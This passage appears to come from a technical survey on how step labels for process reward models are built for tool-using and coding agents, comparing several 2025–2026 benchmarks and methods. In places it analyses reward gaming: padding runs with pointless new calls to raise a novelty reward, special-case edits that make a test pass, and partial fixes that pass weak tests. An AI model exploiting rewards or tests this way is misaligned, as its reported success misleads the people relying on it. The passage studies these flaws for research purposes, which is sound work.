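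Each step gets one of three labels:

- **+1** for a step that is correct given the information available at the time and clearly moves the task closer to success. Reducing the remaining uncertainty counts as moving closer.
- **0** for a reasonable step with little or no clear effect, such as a search that yields little. A sensible tool call that fails for an outside reason, such as a timeout, usually gets this label too.
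- **−1** for a step that contains a factual error, misreads a tool's output, breaks a constraint or invents evidence. Repeating a failed action without a meaningful change also counts.

By these criteria, opening the wrong file in the three-file case deserves +1, because it narrows down where the fault could be. Step 4 of the invented run would probably get +1 too. Step 2 is harder to label, because the label depends on how much reason the agent had to suspect utils.py.

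Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and settled their differences by discussion. They initially agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These figures imply that the experts would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. They could also consult labels suggested by three language models, but their final labels matched those of any one model on only 67% to 72% of steps.

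The criteria contain a conflict that careful annotators can't fully resolve. They are instructed to judge each step only on what was known at that point. Yet according to the benchmark's own analysis, the usefulness of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for instance from whether the agent uses what it retrieved. An annotator who follows the instruction strictly therefore has to label some steps without the evidence of whether they were useful.

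A heuristic rule could copy part of this scheme. Identical calls are easy to detect, so a rule can label the first unproductive read neutral and the third identical read negative. But it can't check whether a read reduced the uncertainty, because that depends on what the agent had reason to suspect beforehand.

Language models also find this boundary difficult. The benchmark tested 20 as judges, giving each a prompt with the same criteria. None was a PRM trained on a rule's labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in thinking mode, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It identified the first erroneous step, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The best open model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, scored 68.5% and 52.0% on the same measures. Newer models would probably do better. A judge that mistakes a harmless exploratory step for an error, or the reverse, can put the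 first error in the wrong place even if it labels nearly all the other steps correctly, which may help explain the drop from the first measure to the second.

Longer searches make the labelling harder. Qwen3-4B matched the human labels on 58.6% of steps in HotpotQA but only 35.8% in GAIA, where the questions take more steps to research.

Neutral steps were harder for both Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the Qwen3 model to label than correct or erroneous ones. Both models gave +1 too often, frequently to neutral steps. A step such as opening a fourth file can be acceptable exploration (0), a redundant attempt (−1) or part of an exhaustive search that the task requires (+1), and failing to tell these apart was a typical mistake.

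A model used this way as a judge therefore gives too much credit to information-gathering steps that achieve little, whereas a rule based on task state gives too little credit to useful ones.

One of the benchmark's selection experiments is consistent with this. Five models each chose among eight runs at the same GAIA question. Choosing the run with the highest share of positive steps was more accurate than choosing the run with the most positive steps, by about 4 to 8 percentage points for every model. Counting positive steps favours long runs, and if a judge gives +1 too readily, an agent can get a high count just by continuing to search.

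### Recoverable errors in data analysis

Some exploratory steps produce an error message, and existing PRMs tend to score these too low. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that analyse data by writing and running code. In one example, the agent assumes that a table has a column called "dataset" and gets an error because it doesn't. The failed attempt uses one turn but corrects the agent's false belief about the data, so it can then inspect the file and use the right name.

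The team collected steps with such errors from runs that still reached the correct answer, and scored them with three general PRMs. The scores were often low, as if the errors had made the runs fail. A search procedure guided by these scores would discard runs that were about to recover. The exit-status rule from the previous section has the same flaw.

The PRMs also marked faulty steps as correct. In another example, the agent's code was supposed to draw a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map. The code output a message that it had saved the image, and the PRM marked the step as correct even though the zone was missing.

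Qiu and colleagues built their own PRM, DataPRM, with three labels. A step gets 1 if it is sound and advances the solution directly, 0 if it contains an error from which the run can't recover, and 0.5 if it contains a minor error that gives the agent a chance to correct itself. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, assigned the labels by following examples that human experts had checked, so they aren't heuristic labels in the sense used here. In a manual check of 100 labels, 86 were correct. DataPRM has four billion parameters and learned from over 7,000 labelled examples. It can run its own code to check a step before scoring it.

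The middle label is for attempts that failed in a useful way, so it covers different steps from AgentProcessBench's neutral label. The definitions don't make clear how to label a file read that succeeds and rules something out, because it isn't an error but doesn't directly advance the solution either.

On DABStep, a benchmark of multi-step data analysis questions, the team used each PRM to select one of 16 runs by a much larger model. Taking the most common answer, without a PRM, gave 38.0% accuracy. The general PRMs all did worse, and the best reached 34.2%. Accuracy with one 72-billion-parameter PRM fell from 31.3% to 29.1% as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16. DataPRM reached 40.9%. On a set of 78 scientific analysis tasks, DataPRM beat the most common answer by only two tasks, 25.6% to 23.1%.

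The middle label seems to account for a small part of DataPRM's lead over the general PRMs. With 16 candidates, an otherwise similar version without the label scored 39.8% on DABStep, 1.1 percentage points below the full version. The difference was 1.8 points with eight candidates and 0.4 with four. The simplest version, which had neither the middle label nor the ability to run code, still reached 38.9%.

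The team also used DataPRM's scores to train an agent, with half of the reward based on the outcome and half on the average step score. Suppose a successful run has four steps, three of them faultless and one a recoverable error. With the middle label, the average step score is 0.875, and the total reward is about 0.06 lower than for a faultless run. If the error scored zero, the average would be 0.75 and the total reward would be 0.125 lower. The middle label therefore weakens the agent's incentive to avoid the error but doesn't remove it.

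The trained agent scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two other sets of data questions, and did better than an agent trained on outcome rewards alone. Its choices of words and actions also stayed more varied during training, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign of more thorough exploration. They didn't compare the agent with one trained on two-valued step labels, so the results support step rewards in general but don't show how much the middle label helped.

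### Rewarding new evidence

A neutral label protects exploratory steps from punishment, but it doesn't encourage the useful ones. Useful steps can be encouraged more directly in search agents, because a designer may know in advance which facts the agent needs to find. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that a program has built by linking facts and replacing the names with vague descriptions. The program keeps the list of facts, called evidence claims. In one example, the agent has to identify an academic journal from clues about a concert tour, a film about a US president and a writer's research. One of the question's seven claims is that the film *Lincoln* came out in 2012.

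After each run, a language-model judge reads everything the agent retrieved and finds the earliest source that explicitly supports each claim. If the question has $K$ claims, the reward for a step is

$$r_t = \frac{\text{claims first supported at step } t}{K}$$

The first search that finds the release date of *Lincoln* earns a reward of 1/7, or about 0.14. Finding the same fact again earns nothing, so the agent can't accumulate reward by repeating a successful search. The judge's findings determine the reward directly, without a PRM.

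Each step then also receives credit for later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. The method compares each step's discounted total with those of other steps on the same question, preferably steps that began with exactly the same claims already found. If there are too few of these, it uses steps that began with the same number of claims, and if there are still too few, it uses all steps on the question. As a result, a search by an agent that has found nothing yet is not normally compared with a search by an agent that already had most of the facts.

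Luo and colleagues first checked whether runs that found more of the claims were more likely to answer correctly. Across 320 questions with eight runs each, the median correct run found 42% of the claims and the median incorrect run found 26%. The typical correct run still missed more than half of the claims, so agents evidently knew many of them already or could manage without them. A step that earns no reward may therefore have skipped a claim the agent didn't need to find.

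Training with these rewards raised the average score across five search benchmarks by 5.0 percentage points over ordinary GRPO for a four-billion-parameter agent, and by 3.6 points for a 30-billion-parameter agent. The biggest gain was on GAIA, where the smaller agent went from 34.8% to 45.9%. On BrowseComp, a much harder set, it went only from 6.7% to 8.0%. Doubling the weight of the step rewards from its best setting cut the GAIA score to 37.2%, close to the result without them. The judge seems fairly reliable, though the check was small. In ten runs with 67 claims, it agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time on whether a claim had support.

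Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a search can be valuable because it narrows the possibilities, but their reward counts only facts on the list, so it can't credit a search for ruling something out. For example, an agent might try three archives for an article and find one of the seven claims only in the third. If it finds nothing further, the discounted totals for the three searches are 0.129, 0.136 and 0.143. The first two searches would get the same totals if they had been about an unrelated subject.

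The comparison between steps also ignores what an agent learns by ruling out sources. An agent that has eliminated two archives knows more than one that has just started, but neither has found a claim. The method therefore treats their states of knowledge as the same and sets the same expectation for their next search.

Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, reward novelty instead, which doesn't require a list of facts. GPT-4.1 reads each run and labels every search as new or redundant. It treats page reads similarly, and allows one cross-check of each claim on another page before further checks count as redundant. These labels affect the reward in two ways. When the final answer is correct, redundant calls reduce the reward. When it is wrong, the run can still earn something for exploring:

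$$r = 0.1\,F + 0.2 \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta_S}{8}\right) + 0.2 \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta_Q}{16}\right)$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the run follows the required format, $\Delta_S$ is the number of new searches minus the number of redundant ones, and $\Delta_Q$ is the same difference for page reads. A failed run with six new searches, two redundant searches and eight useful page reads gets 0.1 each for format, searches and reads, for a total of 0.3. The caps keep any failed run at or below 0.5, and every successful run gets at least 0.5.

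This rewards a search that rules something out, provided the query is new and the run fails. But GPT-4.1 labels the steps only to calculate one reward for the whole run, so all steps in the run above share the credit, including the two redundant searches. Singh and colleagues call the reward step-level, but the agent gets no direct signal about which searches were good.

Novelty is also a rough proxy for usefulness. A search about an irrelevant person counts as new the first time the agent makes it. The reward for correct answers has a related weakness, because its penalty depends on the share of calls that are redundant. If 5 of 10 calls are redundant, that part of the reward is 0.5. If the agent adds 10 new but pointless calls, the redundant share falls to 5 in 20 and that part of the reward rises to 0.75.

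In the team's comparison, the new reward raised accuracy on all four search benchmarks, by amounts ranging from 0.9 percentage points on Seal0 to 6.8 on WebWalker. The average length of a run also rose from 5,500 to 14,500 tokens, so the comparison can't show whether the agent learned to search better or benefited mainly from searching more.

IGPO's reward, the change in the probability of the correct answer, would in principle directly credit ruling out wrong answers. In the three-file case, ruling out one file raises the probability of the right one from 1/3 to 1/2, for a reward of log(1/2) − log(1/3), or about 0.41. Finding the fault raises it from 1/3 to 1, for a reward of about 1.10. This works only if the model's probabilities change sensibly with what it reads, and IGPO's poor results with a weak model cast doubt on that.

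## What the labels say of partially correct steps and failed runs

A step can be partly correct, or correct but part of a run that fails. Most labelling rules have no label for either case, so they give these steps labels meant for simpler cases.

### Needed steps that make things worse

The SWE-MILE rule gives −0.03 to step 6 of the invented run, which makes the first half of a two-part change, and 0.13 to step 7, which completes it. A PRM trained on these immediate rewards would learn to give low scores to the first half of such changes. An agent trained against that PRM would then avoid any change that temporarily breaks the code, such as renaming a function before updating its callers.

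Passing later rewards back corrects the sign of step 6's label. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the label becomes −0.03 + 0.95 × 0.13, or about 0.09. It would stay positive even if the second half came 28 steps later, provided the steps in between had zero reward.

As with information-gathering steps, this also benefits careless steps. If the agent makes a pointless edit at step 6 that breaks the same test, then undoes it and makes the whole change at step 7, both steps get the same labels as before. A rule would have to use the content of the edits to distinguish the needed first half of a change from a pointless edit, for example by checking whether the lines from step 6 survive in the final patch.

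Other necessary steps leave the indicator unchanged. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to copy files into a backup folder with a tool that accepts only names in the current directory, so the agent must change directory first. A rule that counts copied files would give that step zero. A rule that compares actions with the user's request would do worse, because it would favour an immediate copy command with full file paths, which the tool doesn't allow.

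### Half-right edits and thresholds

A test either passes or fails, so any rule based on tests has a built-in threshold. The table shows four edits the agent could make at step 5, when tests A and B fail and the other ten pass.

| Edit | Work left | More target tests pass | All target tests pass | SWE-MILE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix for A only | The fix for B | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Special case that returns the value test A expects | Everything | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
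| Correct fix for A and B, with a misspelt name that stops the code from loading | One word | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Reworded comment | Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit closest to a full solution gets the lowest reward because it breaks all ten working tests. Correcting the misspelt name then earns 0.2 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.32, more than the total for solving the whole task. The real fix for A and the special case get identical labels under all three rules, because each test still either passes or fails even under a graded rule.

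Human annotators can make finer distinctions, but they also need information from later steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model judges criteria under which a false statement may get a neutral label if no later step relies on it, but gets −1 if one does. A step with a good tool call and a wrong remark can therefore get either label, depending on what the agent does later.

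There is little evidence that graded scores train better agents than thresholded ones. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, built a language-model judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They trained one agent on the judge's yes-or-no verdicts on whole runs and another on its continuous scores. The agent trained on verdicts succeeded on 35.9% of held-out presentation-editing tasks, and the one trained on scores succeeded on 33.6%. Repeated training runs typically varied by about 2 points, so this is no real difference. The experiment tested scores for whole runs, and thresholding may do more damage when applied to the scores of individual steps.

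### Good steps in failed runs

The easiest way to label steps is to copy the run's outcome onto all of them. The human labels in AgentProcessBench show how often this gives a step the wrong sign. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark | Failed runs (mean steps) | Correct steps in failed runs | Successful runs (mean steps) | Incorrect steps in successful runs | Steps with the wrong sign |
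|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 89 (5.2) | 25.5% | 161 (2.7) | 14.0% | 20% |
| GAIA | 167 (7.8) | 27.1% | 83 (4.0) | 12.4% | 24% |
| BFCL | 148 (9.6) | 64.3% | 102 (11.5) | 3.8% | 37% |
| τ²-Bench | 124 (15.8) | 47.3% | 126 (12.6) | 8.0% | 30% |

For GAIA, the 167 failed runs contain about 167 × 7.8 = 1,303 steps, and 27.1% of them, or 353, are correct. The 83 successful runs contain about 83 × 4.0 = 332 steps, and 12.4% of them, or 41, are incorrect. Copying the outcome therefore gives the wrong sign to

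$$\frac{353 + 41}{1303 + 332} \approx 24\%$$

of all steps. This doesn't count neutral steps as errors, although they also get a positive or negative label. If we leave them out of the total as well, the share is about 27%.

Nine in ten of these errors are good steps labeled as bad. In BFCL, most steps in failed runs are correct, so marking every step positive, whatever the outcome, would agree with the annotators more often than copying the outcome does. How many good steps copying mislabels depends partly on when runs go wrong. In τ²-Bench, the first error tends to come late, often when the agent violates a policy after a sound start. Many HotpotQA and GAIA runs go wrong at the first step, for instance through a malformed tool call, so fewer good steps are mislabeled.

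The human labels are also uncertain. The original annotators could see suggestions from language models, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without them. The new labels matched the old ones on 84% of steps. Disagreement over difficult steps probably explains some of the mismatches, but is unlikely to explain most of them.

The 24% is the error rate only if we treat the copied outcomes as judgments of whether each step was correct. A copied outcome is also a value label estimated from a single sampled continuation, the rest of the run. Over many similar steps, the average of these labels approaches the chance of success after such a step, so a PRM meant to predict value could still learn something useful from them.

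The chance of success depends heavily on the task, so a competent search on a hard question mostly gets zeros, while a sloppy one on an easy question mostly gets ones. The PRM may therefore learn to recognise hard questions instead of good searches. Run length also distorts the labels. A third of the GAIA runs succeeded, but failed runs were longer, so only a fifth of the steps came from successful runs. A PRM that learned only the average label would give every step 0.20.

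### Steps after an error

An agent that makes a mistake may follow it with several competent steps based on a false premise. AgentProcessBench labels these steps −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. Many of the steps labeled incorrect in the previous table may therefore be sound steps that followed a mistake, and judging each step on its own would probably raise the 24%.

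Wan and colleagues use a more lenient criterion for the human labels in CUAStepBench, their benchmark of 278 computer-use runs. A step counts as erroneous only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result. A detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it.

Their judge assigns each step to one of nine classes. Each class has a score used in training and counts as either correct or erroneous when they compare the judge with human labels.

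| Class | Definition | Score | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes a sub-goal | +0.15 | Correct |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option when this takes icon recognition or knowledge of the application | +0.10 | Correct |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 | Correct |
| Neutral | On the right route, but fits no other class | 0 | Correct |
| Off path | A detour, or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 | Correct |
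| Missed correction | Continues past a visible sign of a problem | −0.05 | Correct |
| Wrong action | A wrong operation that a later step uses or that spoils the final result | −0.15 | Erroneous |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action whose result the agent has already seen and no later step needs | −0.05 | Erroneous |
| False claim | Claims an incomplete task is complete, when no earlier wrong action caused the failure | −0.15 | Erroneous |

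This scheme would probably label step 6 of the invented run neutral and step 7 a milestone, so it would not penalize the necessary first half of the change.

The two criteria produce different labels when a run includes a detour. Suppose the agent misreads its search results in a shorter version of the repository task.

| Step | AgentProcessBench | SeekJudge class and score | SeekJudge counts it as |
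|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches; the results list parser.py | +1 | Neutral, 0 | Correct |
| 2. Misreads the results and opens lexer.py | −1 | Off path, −0.05 | Correct |
| 3. Looks for the fault in lexer.py | −1 | Off path, −0.05 | Correct |
| 4. Rereads the results, sees the mistake and opens parser.py | +1 | Error correction, +0.05 | Correct |
| 5. Edits parser.py; all tests pass | +1 | Milestone, +0.15 | Correct |
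| 6. Submits | +1 | Neutral, 0 | Correct |

AgentProcessBench finds two errors in this run and SeekJudge finds none. The two would still label step 3 differently even if one argued that step 2 is a wrong action because step 3 continues from it. A PRM trained on one set of labels will therefore look inaccurate when tested on the other, even if it has perfectly learned the labels it was trained on.

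The difference may be large in practice. Based on the figures in the previous section, roughly a third of the steps in AgentProcessBench are incorrect, while about 500 of the 5,634 steps in CUAStepBench (9%) are errors. The two benchmarks use different agents and tasks, so the criteria can't explain the whole gap, but they do tend to produce a gap in this direction.

SeekJudge's scores still discourage detours in training. The reward for a run includes twice its average step score, which is about 0.03 for the run above. Without the detour, the run's four steps would score 0, 0, 0.15 and 0, and this part of the reward would be 0.075. When Wan and colleagues also rewarded each step with its own score, the change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 percentage points across six settings.

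Penalising every step that depends on an error encourages the agent to correct itself quickly, but also to stop, because each further step on a false premise lowers its average label. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents in their data but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. Qwen3-4B had not been trained on these labels, but an agent trained on the share of correct steps could learn to do the same.

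A labelling mistake also affects more steps under this rule. If a judge places the first error at step 4 of a 16-step run when it came at step 12, up to eight good steps get the wrong label. Judges also have more trouble finding the first error in long runs. On the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, their accuracy at locating it fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, while their accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13.

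Fan and colleagues tested the rule by having three language models choose among eight runs at each GAIA question, with and without it. Removing the rule raised the share of correct choices from 49.1% to 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but lowered it from 64.2% to 50.9% for that model's thinking version and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps when the model judging the runs can follow a chain of errors. That is plausible, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 53 questions, which would make the changes two, seven and three questions.

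A heuristic rule can apply such a penalty only where the dependence is visible in the record. For example, it could mark every step negative while a previously passing test stays broken. But that rule would also penalize an agent for working steadily through a long change that has to break something first. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in failed runs by labelling only the first error and leaving out everything after it. This loses some data, but they don't have to decide how to label a step that is reasonable in itself but rests on a false premise.

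### Runs that pass by trial and error

Successful runs contain bad steps too, and labeling each step with the run's outcome rewards them. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents reach a working patch through a poor process. It covers 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 bug-fixing tasks, and 1,136 of the runs passed.

Their method uses rules throughout and never calls a language model. It labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, using the history to settle unclear cases. Reading a file before any edit counts as exploration, for instance, while rereading an edited file counts as verification. It then merges passing runs of the same task into a graph in which shared actions form common nodes and different strategies form branches. Each run is compared with a graph that excludes it and gets a score from 0 to 100:

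$$q = 25\,C + 25\,H + 18\,S + 12\,W + 10\,M + 10\,P$$

All six terms lie between 0 and 1. $C$ is the share of the best-matching path that the run covers, $S$ the share of the expected kinds of work it includes, $W$ the similarity in the order of that work and $M$ the match between individual actions. $P$ is 1 if the run passed. $H$ measures coherence:

$$H = \frac{\text{forward moves}}{\text{forward moves} + \text{backward moves}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{blind retries}}{\text{all transitions}}\right)$$

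Going from exploration to implementation is a forward move, and returning from verification to exploration is a backward one. Blind retries repeat much the same attempt.

A passing run with a score below 47 is a "Lucky Pass". There were 122 of these, or 10.7% of passing runs, and the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. In 42 of them (3.7% of all passes), the agent kept trying until something worked. These runs averaged 36 actions, about 20 of them wasted, so giving every step its run's outcome as a label would mark more than 800 wasted actions as positive. Another 19 were short runs that skipped verification.

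A further 41 runs had what Sahoo and colleagues call an incomplete implementation, a partial fix that passed because the tests didn't cover the rest. Because of the test threshold, these partial fixes also counted as full successes. However, Sahoo and colleagues sorted the runs automatically, and the main sign that a fix was incomplete was its low overlap with the reference, 17% on average, which a small but complete fix could also have.

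The 10.7% also depends on the cut-off of 47, which came from a different score, where it best separated passing from failing runs in an earlier sample. Human annotators checked the labels for kinds of work, with good results, but did not check whether the lucky runs were really lucky. Blind retries were more common in the best-scoring passes (44.5%) than in the lucky ones (39.3%), but they wasted far more actions in the lucky ones, at 11.4 per affected run compared with 2.7.

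The same scores show that failed runs can contain a lot of good work. Of the 679 failed runs, 54.9% scored at least 40, which means they stayed fairly close to a known good process. Every lucky pass scored below 47, or below 37 without the 10 points it got for passing. Failed runs got no such points, so all of these had a better process score than any lucky pass. A PRM trained on step labels copied from each run's outcome would learn to score the lucky passes higher.

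Sahoo and colleagues haven't trained an agent to test whether removing lucky passes from the training data helps, though the idea seems sensible. They class 15 of the 122 lucky passes as sound approaches that differ from the reference, so removing them all would also remove valid solutions.

### Valid routes that differ from the reference

About 53% of the passing runs in the AGENTLENS data took an unusual but coherent route. Their actions matched the reference poorly, even though the reference combined several successful runs. A rule based on matching alone would have marked down these runs.

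ToolPRMBench is built around single reference runs, with a filter to remove the bad labels this produces. It contains just under 1,000 pairs of actions, one labelled correct and one incorrect, taken from four existing benchmarks for tool use. Li and colleagues collected the pairs in two ways:

- They gave a model the reference run up to some step and asked for the next action. If its tool or main arguments differed from the reference, that action became the incorrect one.
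- They let a model attempt the whole task and kept the failed runs. A language model with access to the reference found the first error and wrote a corrected action.

The first method treats every departure from the reference as a possible error, so three language models voted on whether the supposedly correct action was strictly better than the other. The team kept pairs with three votes in favour and dropped those with none. People checked a subset of the pairs with mixed votes. The filter agreed with human judgement on 96 of 100 randomly sampled results, which is consistent with a true rate of about 90% to 98%.

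The vote should identify alternatives that are just as good as the reference, but it is less likely to identify valid ones that are slightly worse. If the reference opens parser.py straight after the search and the agent runs the failing tests first, all three judges might reasonably prefer the reference. The test run is then labeled incorrect, although it was a sound step. The first method also doesn't execute the alternative, so the judges have to guess whether it would have worked.

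For one of the four source benchmarks, the instructions for finding errors count a skipped or out-of-order milestone as a mistake. If the order doesn't matter, the label is wrong. Judges that also assume the milestones must come in sequence will accept it, so using three judges helps only when they make different mistakes.

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were two of the three judges in the filter, yet when tested on the pairs from BFCL, they picked the correct action only 44.1% and 45.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Li and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the judges had more information when they voted, or many of these pairs came from mixed votes.

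A four-billion-parameter PRM trained partly on BFCL pairs scored 86.4% on the same test. It may have learned real constraints, such as that the copy tool doesn't accept full paths, or just patterns produced by the labelling procedure. It also scored 84.7% on pairs from GTA, a benchmark it wasn't trained on, so it probably learned more than the quirks of BFCL. But the GTA labels also come from reference runs, and a PRM that had only learned to score the conventional next action higher could do well on both.

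## Training the model on heuristic labels

A labelling rule that reads hidden tests or the developers' fix can't run on a new bug, where its scores would be most useful. A PRM trained on the rule's labels needs as input only what the agent can see. It can also score an action before the agent takes it, which a rule based on test results can't do.

These advantages shrink if the rule can run on every training task, as it could in Cui and colleagues' work. A PRM then mostly adds its own errors to the rule's.

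### The procedure

1. Collect runs from several agents, including the one the PRM will score. Keep the failed runs as well as the successful ones.
2. Label every step with the rule, and label a random sample by hand to estimate the rule's error rates.
3. Choose what the model sees: the task, the history and the step. Leave out anything the rule took from the answer key. Include the step's result if the PRM will grade finished steps, and leave it out if the PRM will choose among actions the agent hasn't taken yet.
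4. Split the data by task into a training set and a test set.
5. Fine-tune a language model to predict the labels.

All runs of a task belong in the same set, either training or test. The input for step 7 of a run contains nearly all of the input for step 6, so a random split of steps can put almost the same input in both sets. Different runs of the same task can also leak information. A PRM that has learned from one run that the fault is in parser.py can recognise a good step in another run without judging the step itself. Tasks from one repository also share file names and conventions, so a stricter split puts all tasks from a repository in the same set.

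The language model needs a way to output a score. It can predict a token that stands for "correct" or "incorrect", or a small added network can turn its internal representation of the step into a number. With binary labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy. If $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ and $p_i$ the predicted probability that the label is 1, the loss over $N$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

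For graded labels, developers usually treat the task as regression and minimise the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

If the model cannot distinguish three steps labelled 1, 1 and 0, both cross-entropy and squared error are smallest when it predicts 2/3 for each. A well-trained PRM therefore outputs the average label that the rule gives to steps of that kind. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Predicting 0.01 for a step labelled 1 gives a loss of 4.6 under cross-entropy but 0.98 under squared error, so a few wrong labels can have a larger effect on a model trained with cross-entropy.

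Training the model takes little compute and is easier than collecting the runs and getting the labels right. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues in about 4.25 hours on eight H200 GPUs.

### Two models trained on rule labels

SWE-Shepherd is the closest published match to the procedure above. Dihan used SWE-Bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real GitHub issues, and collected one agent's runs on the 1,794 tasks outside its "Verified" subset. The five-signal rule labelled over 15,000 steps. The PRM's input is the problem statement, the recent history and a candidate action, but not the action's result. The PRM is a language model with an added layer that outputs one number, and Dihan trained it to minimise squared error.

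Two of these choices could weaken the PRM. SWE-Bench takes all its tasks from twelve repositories, so the training and test sets contain different tasks from the same repositories. The rule also penalises repeated actions, but the PRM's input includes only recent history. If the agent repeats an earlier action that is no longer in that history, the label drops for a reason missing from the input.

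In the test, GPT-5 mini attempted 100 tasks from the Verified subset, and the PRM picked the highest-scoring candidate action at each step. The agent resolved 51% of the tasks, compared with 57% without the PRM. It took fewer steps (an average of 12.2 instead of 15.2), but the cost per task rose from $0.029 to $0.053. A difference of six tasks in 100 could be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that the PRM helped the agent fix bugs.

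The average reward was 0.4894 for resolved tasks and 0.4818 for unresolved ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dihan concludes that the reward function is only weakly related to success. One would expect a larger gap because test results are one of the five signals, although a rule could in principle rank the steps within each run well and still give good and bad runs similar averages. The paper doesn't report AUC-ROC, the size of the base model or any check of the labels against human judgement, so it is unclear whether the labels were poor or the PRM failed to learn them.

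A more limited PRM seems to have worked better. *Thinking Longer, Not Larger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides bug fixing into three stages: finding the relevant files, locating the fault and writing the patch. Its PRM scores only the outputs of the first two stages, and the labels come from rules that compare the agent's work with the developers' patch. A first-stage output gets a positive label if its files match those the developers changed. The second-stage label depends on whether the agent's patch edits the same places as the developers' patch.

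The training data came from runs by DeepSeek R1 on issues from 300 repositories, none of them in SWE-Bench. The team had 9,000 issues with working test environments. They built their models on Qwen2.5 Coder 32B and trained the PRM with cross-entropy to output "+" or "−". On a new issue, the agent generates several candidate outputs at each of these two stages, and only those with the highest PRM scores go on to the next stage.

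With a budget of eight attempts, this search raised the share of resolved issues on SWE-Bench Verified from 37.6% to 46.0%. The gain can't all be attributed to the PRM, because the search also ran tests on the patches and used an outcome reward model to choose among those that remained. On a random sample of 100 issues, the full search did better at every budget than a version that kept the tests and the outcome reward model but had no PRM. This comparison is the best evidence that the PRM contributed, though the sample is small.

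In the invented run, the search and the two file reads would form the first stage, with parser.py as its output. That output gets a positive label because it matches the developers' fix. Opening utils.py gets no label of its own, so the rule can't penalise it. However, the agent gets no guidance within a stage, and the rule shares SWE-MILE's bias towards the developers' choice of files.

### Step scores estimated from outcomes

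In *AgentPRM* (a name Choudhury also gave to a different method), Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) estimate each step's label from the outcomes of whole runs rather than from a rule about steps. They support this choice partly with the example of an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the page with the comments, so a rule based on distance from that page would penalise a necessary step. Labels based on outcomes can credit the step, because runs that include it succeed more often.

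Their PRM is meant to capture both the value of a step, which they call *promise*, and its *progress*. Let $M_t$ be the PRM's score for step $t$ and $\hat{Q}_t$ the promise label. For each step, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\right]^2$$

with $\beta = 1$. The progress term adds no new information, since a model that matched every promise label exactly would match every progress label too. It changes which errors cost the most. Suppose the PRM scores two consecutive steps 0.1 too high. The promise terms add up to 0.01, and the progress term for the second step is zero. If it scores one step 0.1 too high and the next 0.1 too low, the promise terms are the same but the progress term adds 0.04. The PRM therefore learns to get the differences between neighbouring steps right, even if all its scores for a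 run are somewhat off. That is useful when the scores have to show which step helped. Removing the term made the agents worse however the team used the PRM to select runs or actions.

The promise labels come from temporal-difference learning, in which a model's later predictions help to correct its earlier ones. If $R$ is the outcome of a run with $T$ steps, and there is no discounting, the label works out as

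$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\left(M_t + \lambda M_{t+1} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t-1} M_{T-1}\right) + \lambda^{T-t} R$$

With the team's $\lambda$ of 0.95, the outcome makes up 95% of the label one step before the end and about 60% ten steps before it. The rest comes from the PRM's own current scores. The labels are therefore largely copies of the outcome and have the faults described in the previous section. The PRM's scores and training on 16 runs per task reduce these faults somewhat.

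The approach did well in simple environments. The team used PRM scores to guide a search that kept eight partial runs and tried eight continuations of each, with a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the agent. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent succeeded on 76.0% of 100 tasks, compared with 54.5% when the search used a PRM trained on step labels that simply copied the outcome. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items, the figures were 56.7% and 44.3%. On BabyAI, a grid world, the two PRMs performed about equally well.

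Xi and colleagues also trained a PRM on labels from sampled continuations. On WebShop, this used 1.9 times as many tokens as their own method and reached 70.5%. The comparison probably makes their own method look better than it should, because the sampled labels were hard labels from 16 continuations per step, twice as many as *Math-Shepherd* used.

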